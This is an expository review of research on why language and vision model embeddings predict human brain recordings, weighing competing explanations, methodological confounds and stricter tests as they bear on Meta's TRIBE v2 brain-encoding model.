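One explanation is that AI models and brains both learn by prediction. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what is coming and learns from its errors. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* supported this idea with scans of 304 people listening to stories. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reported that a word's embedding could predict signals recorded by electrodes in the brain up to 800 milliseconds before the person heard the word. If shared prediction explains the match, the embeddings that are best at predicting the next word should also be best at predicting brain activity.

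Another explanation is that all capable systems converge on the same representation of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same reality. They also argue that fewer representations will work for a model as it learns more tasks, so capable models should end up with similar ones. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had embeddings more similar to each other, and better language models resembled vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, but according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their hypothesis implies that larger models, more broadly trained models and models that combine several senses should all match the brain better.

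Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a more modest explanation. To predict the next word, a model has to learn many features of language, such as parts of speech, topics and what a pronoun refers to. These features also help with many other tasks, including predicting brain activity. On this view, the most general-purpose embeddings should predict brain activity best, even if others predict words better.

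The last two explanations overlap, since a feature may be useful for many purposes because it reflects something real about the world. But Antonello and Huth's account doesn't require AI models and brains to share a geometry, or to keep growing more alike as AI improves.

### Next-word prediction and German translation

Antonello and Huth used each of 97 sets of embeddings, taken from language models, translation models and other language software, to predict the brain scans of five people listening to podcast stories. Embeddings that better predicted the next word also better predicted the scans, with a correlation of 0.847. Earlier researchers had treated this kind of correlation as evidence for predictive coding.

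They then scored how well each set could reproduce the other 96. This measure of generality had a correlation of 0.864 with how well the set predicted brain activity, slightly higher than the correlation for next-word prediction. They also scored how well each set could reproduce the embeddings of an English-to-German translation model, and this score had a correlation of 0.780 with brain prediction. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so that correlation is not evidence that their brains were translating the stories into German. The correlation with next-word prediction is not much better evidence about what the brain is trying to do.

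Comparing layers within one model is a better test. The last of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth predicted brain responses better. Antonello and Huth also fitted a mapping to both layers together, which did slightly worse than the ninth alone. It should have done better if the last layer had contained anything about the brain's responses that the ninth lacked.

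Predictive coding could still be correct, because the brain may predict ideas rather than exact words, or fMRI may be too slow to detect its predictions. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may well do predictive coding, but they argue that encoding scores don't support the theory.

Evidence from brain activity before a word is heard has a similar problem. The word after "Statue of" is very likely to be "Liberty", so a brain that represented only "Statue" would still produce activity that correlates with the embedding of "Liberty". *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with word vectors that represent only the current word and with a description of the sound, neither of which can predict anything. Both showed the supposed signs of prediction. A commentary, *Does the brain really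 know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), adds that encoding methods are correlational and need support from causal experiments.

### Middle layers and intrinsic dimension

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) propose an alternative to the next-word prediction explanation. They suggest that middle layers predict the brain best because they contain the most abstract features, meaning those that can't be read directly from the words or sounds. To track how abstract each layer's features are, they measured the layer's intrinsic dimension.

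A layer may output thousands of numbers for each word while its embeddings vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of independent ways is called the intrinsic dimension. For example, a thread coiled up in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Locating a point in the room takes three numbers, but locating a point on the thread takes only its distance along the thread from one end.

Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a thread, quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid cloud. In general, doubling the distance multiplies the number by roughly 2^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. If a point has 10 neighbours within one unit and 320 within two, the number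 has grown by a factor of 32, or 2^5, so the estimate of d is 5.

Cheng and colleagues studied six language models and three speech models. They used fMRI data from three listeners in the Lebel2023 dataset, which is also part of TRIBE v2's training data. They also used recordings from electrodes in nine other people. In every language model, the last layer was best at predicting the next word, but the layer that best predicted the brain was 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

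Intrinsic dimension also tended to peak in these middle layers. Across all the models' layers, its correlation with the encoding score was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes. For fMRI, next-word prediction explained nothing further once the researchers had accounted for intrinsic dimension. They suggest that a language model first builds a rich description of the text, then discards much of it as it predicts the next word.

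A high intrinsic dimension alone does not make features good at predicting the brain. Cheng and colleagues also generated random features with a high intrinsic dimension, and these reached an encoding score of only about 0.04. The best layers of trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. Prediction therefore depends on what a model has learned, and intrinsic dimension is at most a sign of it. The released TRIBE v2 takes its embeddings from layers at the halfway point and above, so it includes many of the layers that, according to this research, should predict the brain well.

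### Word vectors that ignore context

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much abstraction the match between AI models and the brain requires. They used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Meta used the same recordings as one of TRIBE v2's testing datasets.

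One study compared two kinds of embedding. FastText gives each word the same 300 numbers wherever it appears, while multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer, gives each word numbers that depend on the rest of the sentence. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages.

That result is surprising if the match depends on sophisticated language processing, but FastText and BERT differ in training, vocabulary and size as well as in their use of context. To isolate context, Yang and colleagues compared BERT's final layer with its own input embeddings, which don't yet include information from the surrounding words. In the English data, the final layer predicted the brain better. It explained activity that the input embeddings missed in 46 of 416 brain regions, while the reverse was true in none. Context therefore adds information, but in this study it made less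 difference than the choice between two ways of making word vectors.

The study probably understates the value of context. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while TRIBE v1's score kept rising as its context grew to 1,024 words. *The Little Prince* is also a simple story, and multilingual BERT is a weak model by current standards.

Yang and colleagues also failed to reproduce the link with intrinsic dimension. In BERT, intrinsic dimension peaked at the tenth layer, while the middle layers predicted the brain best. The disagreement may be partly technical, because Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension on a large sample of general text, while Yang and colleagues measured it on the words of the story. Most of BERT's layers also predicted most brain regions about equally well, which left little variation to explain. Still, intrinsic dimension can't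 be a general explanation for why models predict the brain if the link holds in some models but not others.

### Larger language models

Early comparisons suggested that larger models were more similar to the brain. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models and found that their similarity to fMRI data rose with model size and the amount of training data. More recent work suggests that increasing model size stops helping at a relatively small size.

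In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) compared models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using scans of nine people listening to stories from The Moth. They divided each score by an estimate of the noise ceiling, so a perfect score would be 1. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, while the 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower than either. The pattern was the same in the other two families, one of which includes Llama-3.2-3B, the language model used in TRIBE v2.

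The plateau may be due to the test as much as to the models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already scored 0.924, so a larger model had little room to score higher. Oota and colleagues also gave each model at most 20 preceding words, so larger models couldn't use the long passages where they might have an advantage.

Their experiments with damaged models are more informative. When they set half of the 3-billion-parameter model's weights to zero, its encoding score fell only from 0.924 to 0.907. Various compression methods made models worse at grammar and at following a discourse, often without making them worse at predicting brain activity. The 1-billion-parameter models, however, kept much of their linguistic skill but predicted brain activity markedly worse. An encoding score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles language.

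*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) questions whether model size helped in the way researchers assumed. A larger model usually has longer embeddings, which give the mapping more numbers to combine, and even random numbers can improve a fit if there are enough of them. To control for this, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained copies of the same size.

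On most of the five datasets, larger untrained copies also predicted the brain better. The trained models' advantage shrank with size, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters. Taken at face value, this would mean that training contributes little to how well a model of Llama-3.2-3B's size predicts the brain.

That conclusion would go too far. Three of the five datasets record reading times, not brain activity. In one of the two fMRI datasets, each mapping was fitted to only about 200 to 300 sentences, which may be too few to find good weights for embeddings of up to 5,120 numbers. Using about 20 hours of scans per person, Cheng and colleagues found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model's predictions of brain activity kept improving throughout its training.

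Training also changes which parts of the brain a model predicts well. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that a difference in how well a model predicts the two hemispheres emerges as the model learns the rules and patterns of language. This difference is more closely related to the model's grasp of those rules and patterns than to its ability to understand and use language in the world.

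### Training, size and images in vision models

Comparisons between existing models are limited because the models differ in many ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* by training eight versions of Meta's vision model DINOv3 from scratch. They compared the models with brain recordings of people looking at photographs, using fMRI for eight people and MEG for four.

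Size had a consistent but small effect:

| Model | Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The largest model in this table has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its score is only 11% higher. Training mattered far more, tripling the score of an even larger version, with 7 billion parameters, from 0.03 to 0.09. Even the 0.09 is lower than every score in the table, perhaps because the researchers averaged over different brain locations. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of the training. It matched early visual areas first and took much longer to match prefrontal areas.

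The kind of image used in training also affected how well models matched the brain. Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three matched the brain better as training progressed, but the model trained on ordinary photographs matched it best, even in the primary visual cortex.

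This fits the idea of general-purpose features, since edges and textures appear in all three kinds of image. It fits the Platonic hypothesis less well, because satellites and microscopes record the same reality as cameras, but a model trained on their images ends up less similar to the human brain. Huh and colleagues allow for this, because different sensors capture different information. But if the match depends on training on images roughly like what people see, then much of it comes from similar visual input rather than from a single best description of the world.

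### Whether AI models converge with one another

The Platonic hypothesis also depends on the claim that AI models are becoming more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity exaggerate this trend.

Larger models have longer embeddings, and with a limited number of test items, many measures give longer embeddings a higher score even if the embeddings being compared are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances to find a good match by luck, and two 24-layer models give 576.

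Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by measuring similarity on shuffled data, in which each photograph's embedding was paired with the wrong caption, and counting only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. For example, a vision model and a language model might both place gulls next to terns without agreeing on how far either bird is from a boat.

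Huh and colleagues mainly used a measure that compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two models, so part of their finding still holds. Such measures are also much less prone to inflation. If each item has 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 others, two unrelated models will agree on about 1% of those neighbours by chance, however long their embeddings are.

Some of the remaining similarity may come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more similar to one another than trained ones are (0.864 versus 0.612). Gröger and colleagues found that the similarity measure it used is inflated, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

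These findings about similarity between AI models weaken one reason for expecting AI and the brain to have the same representational geometry, but they don't show that the geometries differ. D'Ascoli and colleagues claim a "striking convergence" in representational geometry, which is more than Gröger and colleagues could find even between AI models.

### Whether AI models and brains work in the same order

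The best evidence for shared computation comes from timing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. For nine layers of each language model, the study measured how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain's activity.

Deeper layers matched later brain activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the activity it matched was 0.99. Untrained models showed no such pattern. In the Pythia family, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion. For Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.19 when the model received no earlier words to 0.93 when it received 1,000, with most of the increase in the first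 50.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that language models and brains share "a similar computational path", which TRIBE v2's fMRI data are too slow to show. But two systems can produce features in the same order using different methods, because any system that builds complex features out of simple ones has to produce the simple ones first.

Deeper layers might also match later brain activity simply because they contain more information about the next word, which the listener is hearing by then. At an ordinary speaking pace, the next word begins about 0.4 seconds after the current one. This explanation would help explain why BERT and a similar model, which use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in, matched the brain about as well as the other models but showed a much weaker timing pattern. Raugel and colleagues found that the pattern holds for both expected and surprising words, but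 they sorted words by how predictable each word was, not by how predictable the next word was.

### What the comparisons imply for TRIBE v2

General-purpose features are the best of the three explanations for encoding scores. They account for why middle layers predict the brain better than the last layer, why fixed word vectors do so well, and why a model can lose some of its grammar without losing its match with the brain. Next-word prediction seems to be a good way to learn such features rather than the reason they match. The Platonic hypothesis could still be partly right, but the early leveling-off of scores as models get larger and the effect of image type count against its stronger versions.

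The general-features explanation is rather vague. Almost any embedding that predicts the brain well can be called general after the fact. Intrinsic dimension is the most promising attempt to measure generality in advance, but it has already failed one replication.

If this explanation is right, TRIBE v2 would probably work about as well with many other extractors. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with a 14-billion-parameter language model might help very little. Even FastText might do better than expected, because TRIBE v2's transformer could supply some of the context that FastText lacks.

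We also shouldn't expect TRIBE v2's successors to score much higher just because AI models become more capable. The language models in these comparisons are far weaker than today's leading systems, yet some already predict brain activity in people listening to stories almost as well as the estimated ceiling allows.

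## Whether the match survives stricter tests

A model can predict brain activity well for reasons that have little to do with how the model or the brain represents the world. Scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is watching. Simple properties of a story, such as how fast and how loudly the narrator speaks, also change over time. An embedding that reflects these properties will predict some brain activity even if it contains nothing about what the story means.

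### How a test can leak

If researchers pick the test scans at random, most of those scans will have close neighbours in the training data.

Suppose a person reads four passages of three sentences each, and the scanner gives one reading per sentence. The researchers train a model on the first and third sentences of each passage and test it on the second. The model's only input is which passage a sentence belongs to, so it has no information about language. It predicts the average of the training readings from that passage.

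| Passage | First sentence | Third sentence | Prediction | Second sentence (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 8/√(5 × 14), or 0.96. The readings might be high in passage A only because the scanner had drifted or the reader was more awake. If the researchers instead hold out all of passage A, the model has no readings from that passage to base a prediction on, so it predicts the same value for all three sentences.

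Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They ran it on three datasets from an influential 2021 paper by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who had split their data at random. In that paper, GPT2-XL, an early language model, accounted for all of the explainable variance in one dataset.

With random splits, the language-free model beat GPT2-XL on fMRI of people reading short passages and explained about 100 times as much variance on fMRI of people listening to stories. In the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers looked most brain-like with random splits, but its middle layers did when the researchers held out whole passages.

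Leaks like this can't explain TRIBE's main results. The Algonauts organisers withheld entire films, and the zero-shot tests of TRIBE v2 used new people as well as new stimuli.

Neighbouring points on the cortex also resemble each other, so two smooth brain maps can look alike by chance. To account for this, Strawa randomly rotated TRIBE v2's predicted maps around a sphere, which keeps them smooth but moves them away from the right anatomy. Random rotations almost never placed the model's response to motion as well as the original map did (p = 0.001).

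### Word rate, position and loudness

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove the influence of simple features, because these features follow similar patterns across passages. Feghhi and colleagues found that two such features, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in the passage data.

They also worked out how an untrained network can represent these features. GPT2-XL adds to each word's embedding a list of numbers that depends only on the word's position in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar embeddings even when those numbers are random. Its processing also gives each word's embedding a slightly positive average, so adding up the embeddings of all the words in a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

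TRIBE v2 could pick up word rate in much the same way. It sums the embeddings of words that fall in the same half-second, so fast speech will tend to produce larger numbers than slow speech, whatever the words are.

Simple features also do well against trained models. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, measured how much of GPT2-XL's success they could account for. Suppose simple features explain 4% of the variance in a recording, GPT2-XL explains 5%, and the two together explain 5.5%. GPT2-XL then adds only 1.5 points of its 5, so the simple features account for the other 70% of what it explains. The real figures were higher:

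| Recording | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's success they account for |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages | Position, word rate and fixed word vectors | Over 85% |
| Electrodes, single sentences | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| fMRI, stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

The results were similar for three other language models, including a Llama model. The last row matters least because GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the stories in the 2024 analysis, so there was little to explain.

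These percentages probably make the match look less interesting than it is. Fixed word vectors contain a lot of information about what words mean, so they aren't a trivial feature. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. A feature that only counts words can predict that rise, so a control that removes everything position can predict will also remove some real language processing. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of position from those of language processing.

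Whether loudness counts as a confound depends on the claim being tested. Loud sounds drive the auditory cortex, so a model that uses loudness to predict activity there is relying on a real effect. But a volume meter's readings could also predict that activity, so the prediction would not be evidence that a speech model represents speech as people do.

Strawa did control for loudness in one test of TRIBE v2. People hear some pitches as louder than others, which might have hidden a map of pitch in the model's auditory cortex. Strawa adjusted the tones to sound equally loud, and the map was still missing.

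### Replies to the critics

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed that random splits had undermined central results of the 2021 paper, but worried that readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater". Most of the studies Nastase checked had instead held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories for testing. These included five papers by Charlotte Caucheteux with Jean-Rémi King, who later helped build TRIBE.

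Nastase also pointed out that the three datasets were small and somewhat unusual. In one, people read a sentence at a time with pauses in between, which is very different from listening to a story. A language model has less chance to show an advantage on short, simple material. Feghhi and colleagues had similarly written of their own study that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with many hours per person, such as the Moth stories that TRIBE v2 trains on.

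The critics narrowed their claims. The title of the draft that Nastase reviewed said that illusions of alignment "emerge" from fragile methods, but the published title says only that spurious alignment "can emerge". Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found that only one used random splits. They write that their results do not imply "a field-general failure".

The problem of leaky splits affected a limited set of papers and is largely settled, but the problem of simple features is still open. Many studies now control for word rate, but few control for position. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a position signal in the first 100 seconds of stories, when brain activity changes simply because the story has just begun.

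This signal could affect TRIBE v2's zero-shot scores. If every listener shows it, averaging over listeners will preserve it in the group response. Subtracting a straight line from the recording would not fully remove a change confined to the first 100 seconds. The effect could be small, but d'Ascoli and colleagues could easily check by leaving out the start of each story.

Experiments that change the language model offer another defence. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning. That would be surprising if embeddings predicted brain activity only through word rate and position, since losing that information should do little harm to a model's performance on tasks involving meaning.

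The researchers go further and conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler reading is that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information needed for language tasks, so removing one damages the other. Oota and colleagues found that compression could damage a model's grammar while barely affecting its brain predictions, so the overlap is only partial.

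### A study in which no language model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, put six small language models through four tests and required them to pass all four:

- **Prediction:** the embeddings must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than every one of a set of "severe controls".
- **Relations:** the pattern of a model's scores across recording sites must resemble the pattern found when one site is compared with the others.
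- **Removal:** taking one ingredient out of the embeddings, such as how surprising each word is, must do the most harm to predictions of the brain signals linked to that ingredient.
- **Reliability:** the score must be reasonably high compared with how consistent the brain recordings are with one another.

The severe controls are broken versions of the model's embeddings, or random numbers with similar properties. One control shifts the embeddings in time, so that those for one part of a story line up with the brain's response to another. The shifted embeddings are as smooth and numerous as before, but they no longer describe what the person was hearing. If they predict the brain as well as the correctly timed embeddings do, the original score did not depend on the words.

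Jia combined the results into 146 overall comparisons, and none of them passed. However, most of the comparisons involved models that hadn't predicted the brain recordings to begin with. In the prediction test, only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings before any controls, so the other 92% had no apparent match for the controls to explain away.

The count of improvements over simple features is misleading for the same reason. Jia reports 196 improvements, but only 35 scores were positive. In at least 161 cases, then, the predictions had no positive correlation with the brain and counted as improvements only because the simple features scored even lower.

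Other researchers have predicted electrode recordings from language-model embeddings, so the low scores may reflect this analysis. Jia used previously processed recordings and stored embeddings. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, about half as many as the Llama model in TRIBE v2. Two datasets contained electrode recordings, and the third contained MEG recordings. None of the main analyses used fMRI or TRIBE v2.

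The test was also very strict, because a model had to beat whichever control did best. If a model and eight controls were all equally good, the model would come first only one time in nine, and a model with a small real advantage would still usually lose to the highest-scoring control. One control shuffled the labels of the model's layers but kept the real embeddings. Since many layers predict the brain about equally well, losing to that control doesn't indicate that the embeddings lack relevant information. Losing to random numbers or time-shifted embeddings is stronger evidence against a match, and this also happened often.

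In the removal test, Jia recorded all 4,320 comparisons as failures because no model had passed the prediction test, so the four failures are not independent evidence.

Jia checked that the tests could detect a real match. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four tests. In a more realistic check, Jia treated one brain recording as if it were the model and compared it with another. The recording passed on all nine summary measures in the Brain Treebank dataset, where Jia compared repeated sessions, but on none in the Podcast ECoG dataset, where Jia compared different people. A language model's failure on the Podcast ECoG data therefore means little, because another person's brain recording failed there too.

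The successful check also used a different dataset from most of the results it was meant to support. The relational comparisons of language models mainly used the MEG dataset, as did 134 of the 146 overall comparisons.

Jia reasonably concludes that the results limit what prediction scores can prove and are not a verdict on all language models. The study is more useful as a list of controls than as evidence against a match. Running the same controls on a model that predicts the brain well, such as TRIBE v2, would be much more informative.

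### Unfamiliar levels of Super Mario

A model can pass a test without leaks and still fail on material slightly different from its training data. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, Paugam and colleagues, 2025) showed this with fMRI recordings of five people playing *Super Mario Bros.* for a total of 84 hours. The recordings come from the Courtois project, which also supplied most of TRIBE v2's training data.

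Harel and colleagues predicted the players' brain activity from three sources: a small neural network trained to play the game, an untrained copy of that network, and the contents of the game console's memory. For each source, they fitted a weighted sum of its values to brain activity from 20 levels of the game, then tested it on new attempts at those levels and on two unseen levels.

On the familiar levels, all three sources explained about 30% of the variance in the best-predicted areas, with the trained network slightly ahead. On the two new levels, all three scores fell sharply. For most players, the drop was larger than any difference between the sources.

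The console's memory shows most clearly that a source can predict brain activity without resembling a brain. It scored well on familiar levels, although a 1983 console doesn't represent the game as a person does. The memory holds every detail of the game's state, so a mapping with thousands of weights can find some combination that tracks a player's brain activity.

TRIBE holds up better than this, probably in part because its extractors had already learned from enormous amounts of video, speech and text. V-JEPA 2, for example, had probably seen nature documentaries before, even though TRIBE's mapping had not. Even so, TRIBE v1's correlation fell by about a third from *Friends* to unfamiliar films, and the variance it explained fell by more than half. The Mario network had learned from the same 20 levels as its mapping, and networks trained this way are known to handle small changes badly.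 The Mario study used only two new levels, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but any encoding model that researchers test only on familiar material may also do worse on new material.

### Matching the pattern across brain regions

Even a good score on new material may not distinguish one model from another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. The recordings come from the BOLD Moments dataset, which TRIBE v2 also trains on. Many quite different models scored about equally well in most brain regions. The best overall were from the V-JEPA 2 family, which includes TRIBE v2's video extractor.

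Höfling and colleagues propose a further requirement. A model of a brain region should relate to the *other* regions in the way that region does. For example, one person's primary visual cortex predicts another person's primary visual cortex well, nearby areas less well and distant areas poorly. Here are invented scores for two models that match primary visual cortex equally:

| Source of the prediction | Primary visual cortex | Intermediate area | Face area |
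|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's primary visual cortex | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The models would tie on an ordinary benchmark of primary visual cortex, but only model A's scores fall from left to right as the brain's do. The correlation between its row and the brain's is 1, while for model B it is −0.5. Model B contains information about primary visual cortex, but at least as much about faces, so it isn't a good model of that region in particular.

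In the real data, these patterns were very consistent from person to person, but every model fell short of that consistency, especially the V-JEPA models. Höfling and colleagues used the pattern to narrow down the best candidates for each region, and they ruled out the V-JEPA models for most regions. With a weighted sum, these models predict early and higher visual areas about equally well. This is useful for predicting the whole brain, but it is unlike any single part of the brain.

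The main version of this test uses representational similarity analysis, which measures how different each pair of clips is in the model and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. It fits no weights, so a flexible mapping can't reshape the embeddings to match the brain. This makes it a fairly direct test of the geometry claim, and TRIBE v2's video extractor did poorly on it when the researchers looked across brain regions.

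One reasonable objection is that the test compares only one layer with one region, and a network might divide up the work differently from the brain while still containing similar representations overall. But accepting this objection means giving up the popular idea that a network's layers correspond to successive brain areas. Yang and colleagues also found evidence against that idea: most of BERT's layers predict most regions about equally well.

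The test has to use the embeddings and not TRIBE v2's final predictions, because the output layer could learn the relations between regions from the scans.

### As close as one brain is to another

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should match a brain as closely as brains match each other. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The NeuroAI version requires both the model's behaviour and its internal representations to pass.

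This gives the scores a natural scale, but the result depends on whether researchers compare each person with one other person or with the average of several. Suppose half the variance in each person's recording is a response that everyone shares, and the rest is specific to that person or noise. One person's recording would then correlate at 0.5 with another person's and at 0.67 with the average of nine others. A perfect model of the shared response would reach 0.71. A model that scores 0.55 would therefore do better than one other person but worse than the average of nine.

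Höfling and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a weighted sum. The best vision models matched or beat the person-to-person standard in almost every region. With representational similarity analysis, the models had not reached that point. The researchers take the weighted-sum result to mean the test has become too easy, and suggest the average of the other people may be a more meaningful target.

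TRIBE v2's predictions match the group response better than most individuals' recordings do, but this doesn't show that the model meets the standard, because the comparison favours it in two ways. Its predictions contain little noise, and it learned its mapping from hundreds of hours of scans, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues compared each person's raw recording directly with the group. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of mapping from one person's brain to another's and test whether the AI embeddings predict the second person's responses as well. The behavioural half of the standard doesn't apply to TRIBE v2, which only predicts scans, though researchers could apply it to the extractors.

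### Where TRIBE v2 stands

| Test | Has TRIBE v2 faced it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New films, stories and people | Yes | Good predictions of the group response |
| Predicted maps against randomly rotated ones | Yes, by Strawa | Passed for motion, failed for pitch and for left and right |
| Comparison with word rate, loudness and position | No | |
| Time-shifted or shuffled embeddings | No | |
| Pattern across brain regions | Only the V-JEPA 2 family | Poor match in most regions |
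| As close as brains are to each other | Only against the group response | Beat most individuals, in a comparison that favours it |

The untested rows matter because the linear baseline in the v2 paper uses the same embeddings as TRIBE v2. If those embeddings encode word rate or loudness, both models benefit, so comparing the two can't reveal that benefit.

Word rate can't explain why TRIBE v2 separates faces from places, because the photographs in that experiment contained no speech and appeared in random order. It also can't explain why the model's synthetic scans helped to train image decoders. However, visual features such as brightness or the number of straight edges might still contribute to both results.

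The case that the match survives stricter tests is weaker for stories and films, which supply most of the evidence about language. Nobody has measured how much of the score simple features account for in these recordings, so the share could be large or small.

Defenders could also reply that TRIBE v2 is a tool for predicting scans, so it doesn't matter whether its extractors resemble the brain. Höfling and colleagues would largely agree, since they think ordinary scores may be enough to identify a useful tool. But defenders who say this can't also cite those scores as evidence of a "striking convergence".

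Researchers could check this directly by training TRIBE's transformer only on loudness, word rate, position in the story, brightness and motion, then testing it on the same unfamiliar films. If it scored nearly as well as TRIBE v2, most of the match would have little to do with AI. A much lower score would greatly weaken the usual objection that simple confounds explain the match.

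## The claim that this is a step toward AI that understands people

The claim that TRIBE v2 is a step toward AI that "really understands us" comes from a summary on NewsBytes, a news site. It doesn't appear in Meta's announcement or in the paper. Jean-Rémi King and Stéphane d'Ascoli, two of the model's creators, didn't make it in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* either, although both talked there about where the work might lead.

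The title of Meta's announcement describes a model "Trained to Understand How the Human Brain Processes Complex Stimuli", which a hurried reader could misread as a claim that the model understands people. Meta also suggests that researchers can "apply brain insights to build better AI systems", but gives no example of such an insight or method for applying one.

The phrase "digital twin" adds to the confusion. Engineers use it for a computer model of one particular machine, such as a jet engine, which they update with readings from that machine. The public TRIBE v2 isn't a twin of anyone in this sense, because it predicts an average response and receives no readings from a user's brain. In the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues use the milder phrase "digital model".

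Meta's own closest statement to this claim is in *Personal Superintelligence*, which was published eight months before TRIBE v2's release and isn't about TRIBE. In it, Mark Zuckerberg described future AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals". He expected devices such as glasses to supply the context by seeing and hearing what their wearers do, and didn't mention brain scans.

A "step toward AI that understands people" could mean progress toward better AI built on principles found in the brain, AI that predicts how people react, or AI that grasps what someone means or wants. TRIBE v2 could help with one of these without helping with the others.

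### Training AI on brain data

King, who leads Meta's Brain & AI team, pointed out in The Decoder's *Meta Neuroscientist King* (2025) that the layers of artificial neural networks were inspired by neuroscience. But he thought it unlikely that the next breakthrough design would come directly from a neuroscience lab. His own group had stopped trying to invent one, largely because so many AI teams were already working on the problem.

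King is also interested in how efficiently people learn. He told IBM Think that humans learn to speak from a few million words, using a brain that runs on 20 watts. Copying that efficiency would help AI enormously, but TRIBE v2 is poorly suited to showing how to do it. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that they model a "static, adult brain state". The people in the scanner had learned to speak decades earlier, and a model can predict their responses without containing information about how they learned.

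King's account of the evidence gives another reason for caution. He told The Decoder that the strongest predictor of how brain-like a model's embeddings are is how well the model does its own task. If skill makes models brain-like, then making a model more brain-like won't necessarily make it more skilled. (People who read a lot may be more likely to wear glasses, but wearing glasses doesn't make anyone well read.)

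Researchers can test this claim by brain-tuning, which adjusts an AI model's own weights so that its embeddings predict brain scans better. TRIBE v2 doesn't do this, because its extractors stay frozen. In an early example, BrainWavLM (2025), Nishitha Vattikonda and colleagues tuned the speech model WavLM. Cheng and colleagues later followed the same procedure for three listeners, training a separate model on each person's scans and giving it four seconds of sound at a time instead of two.

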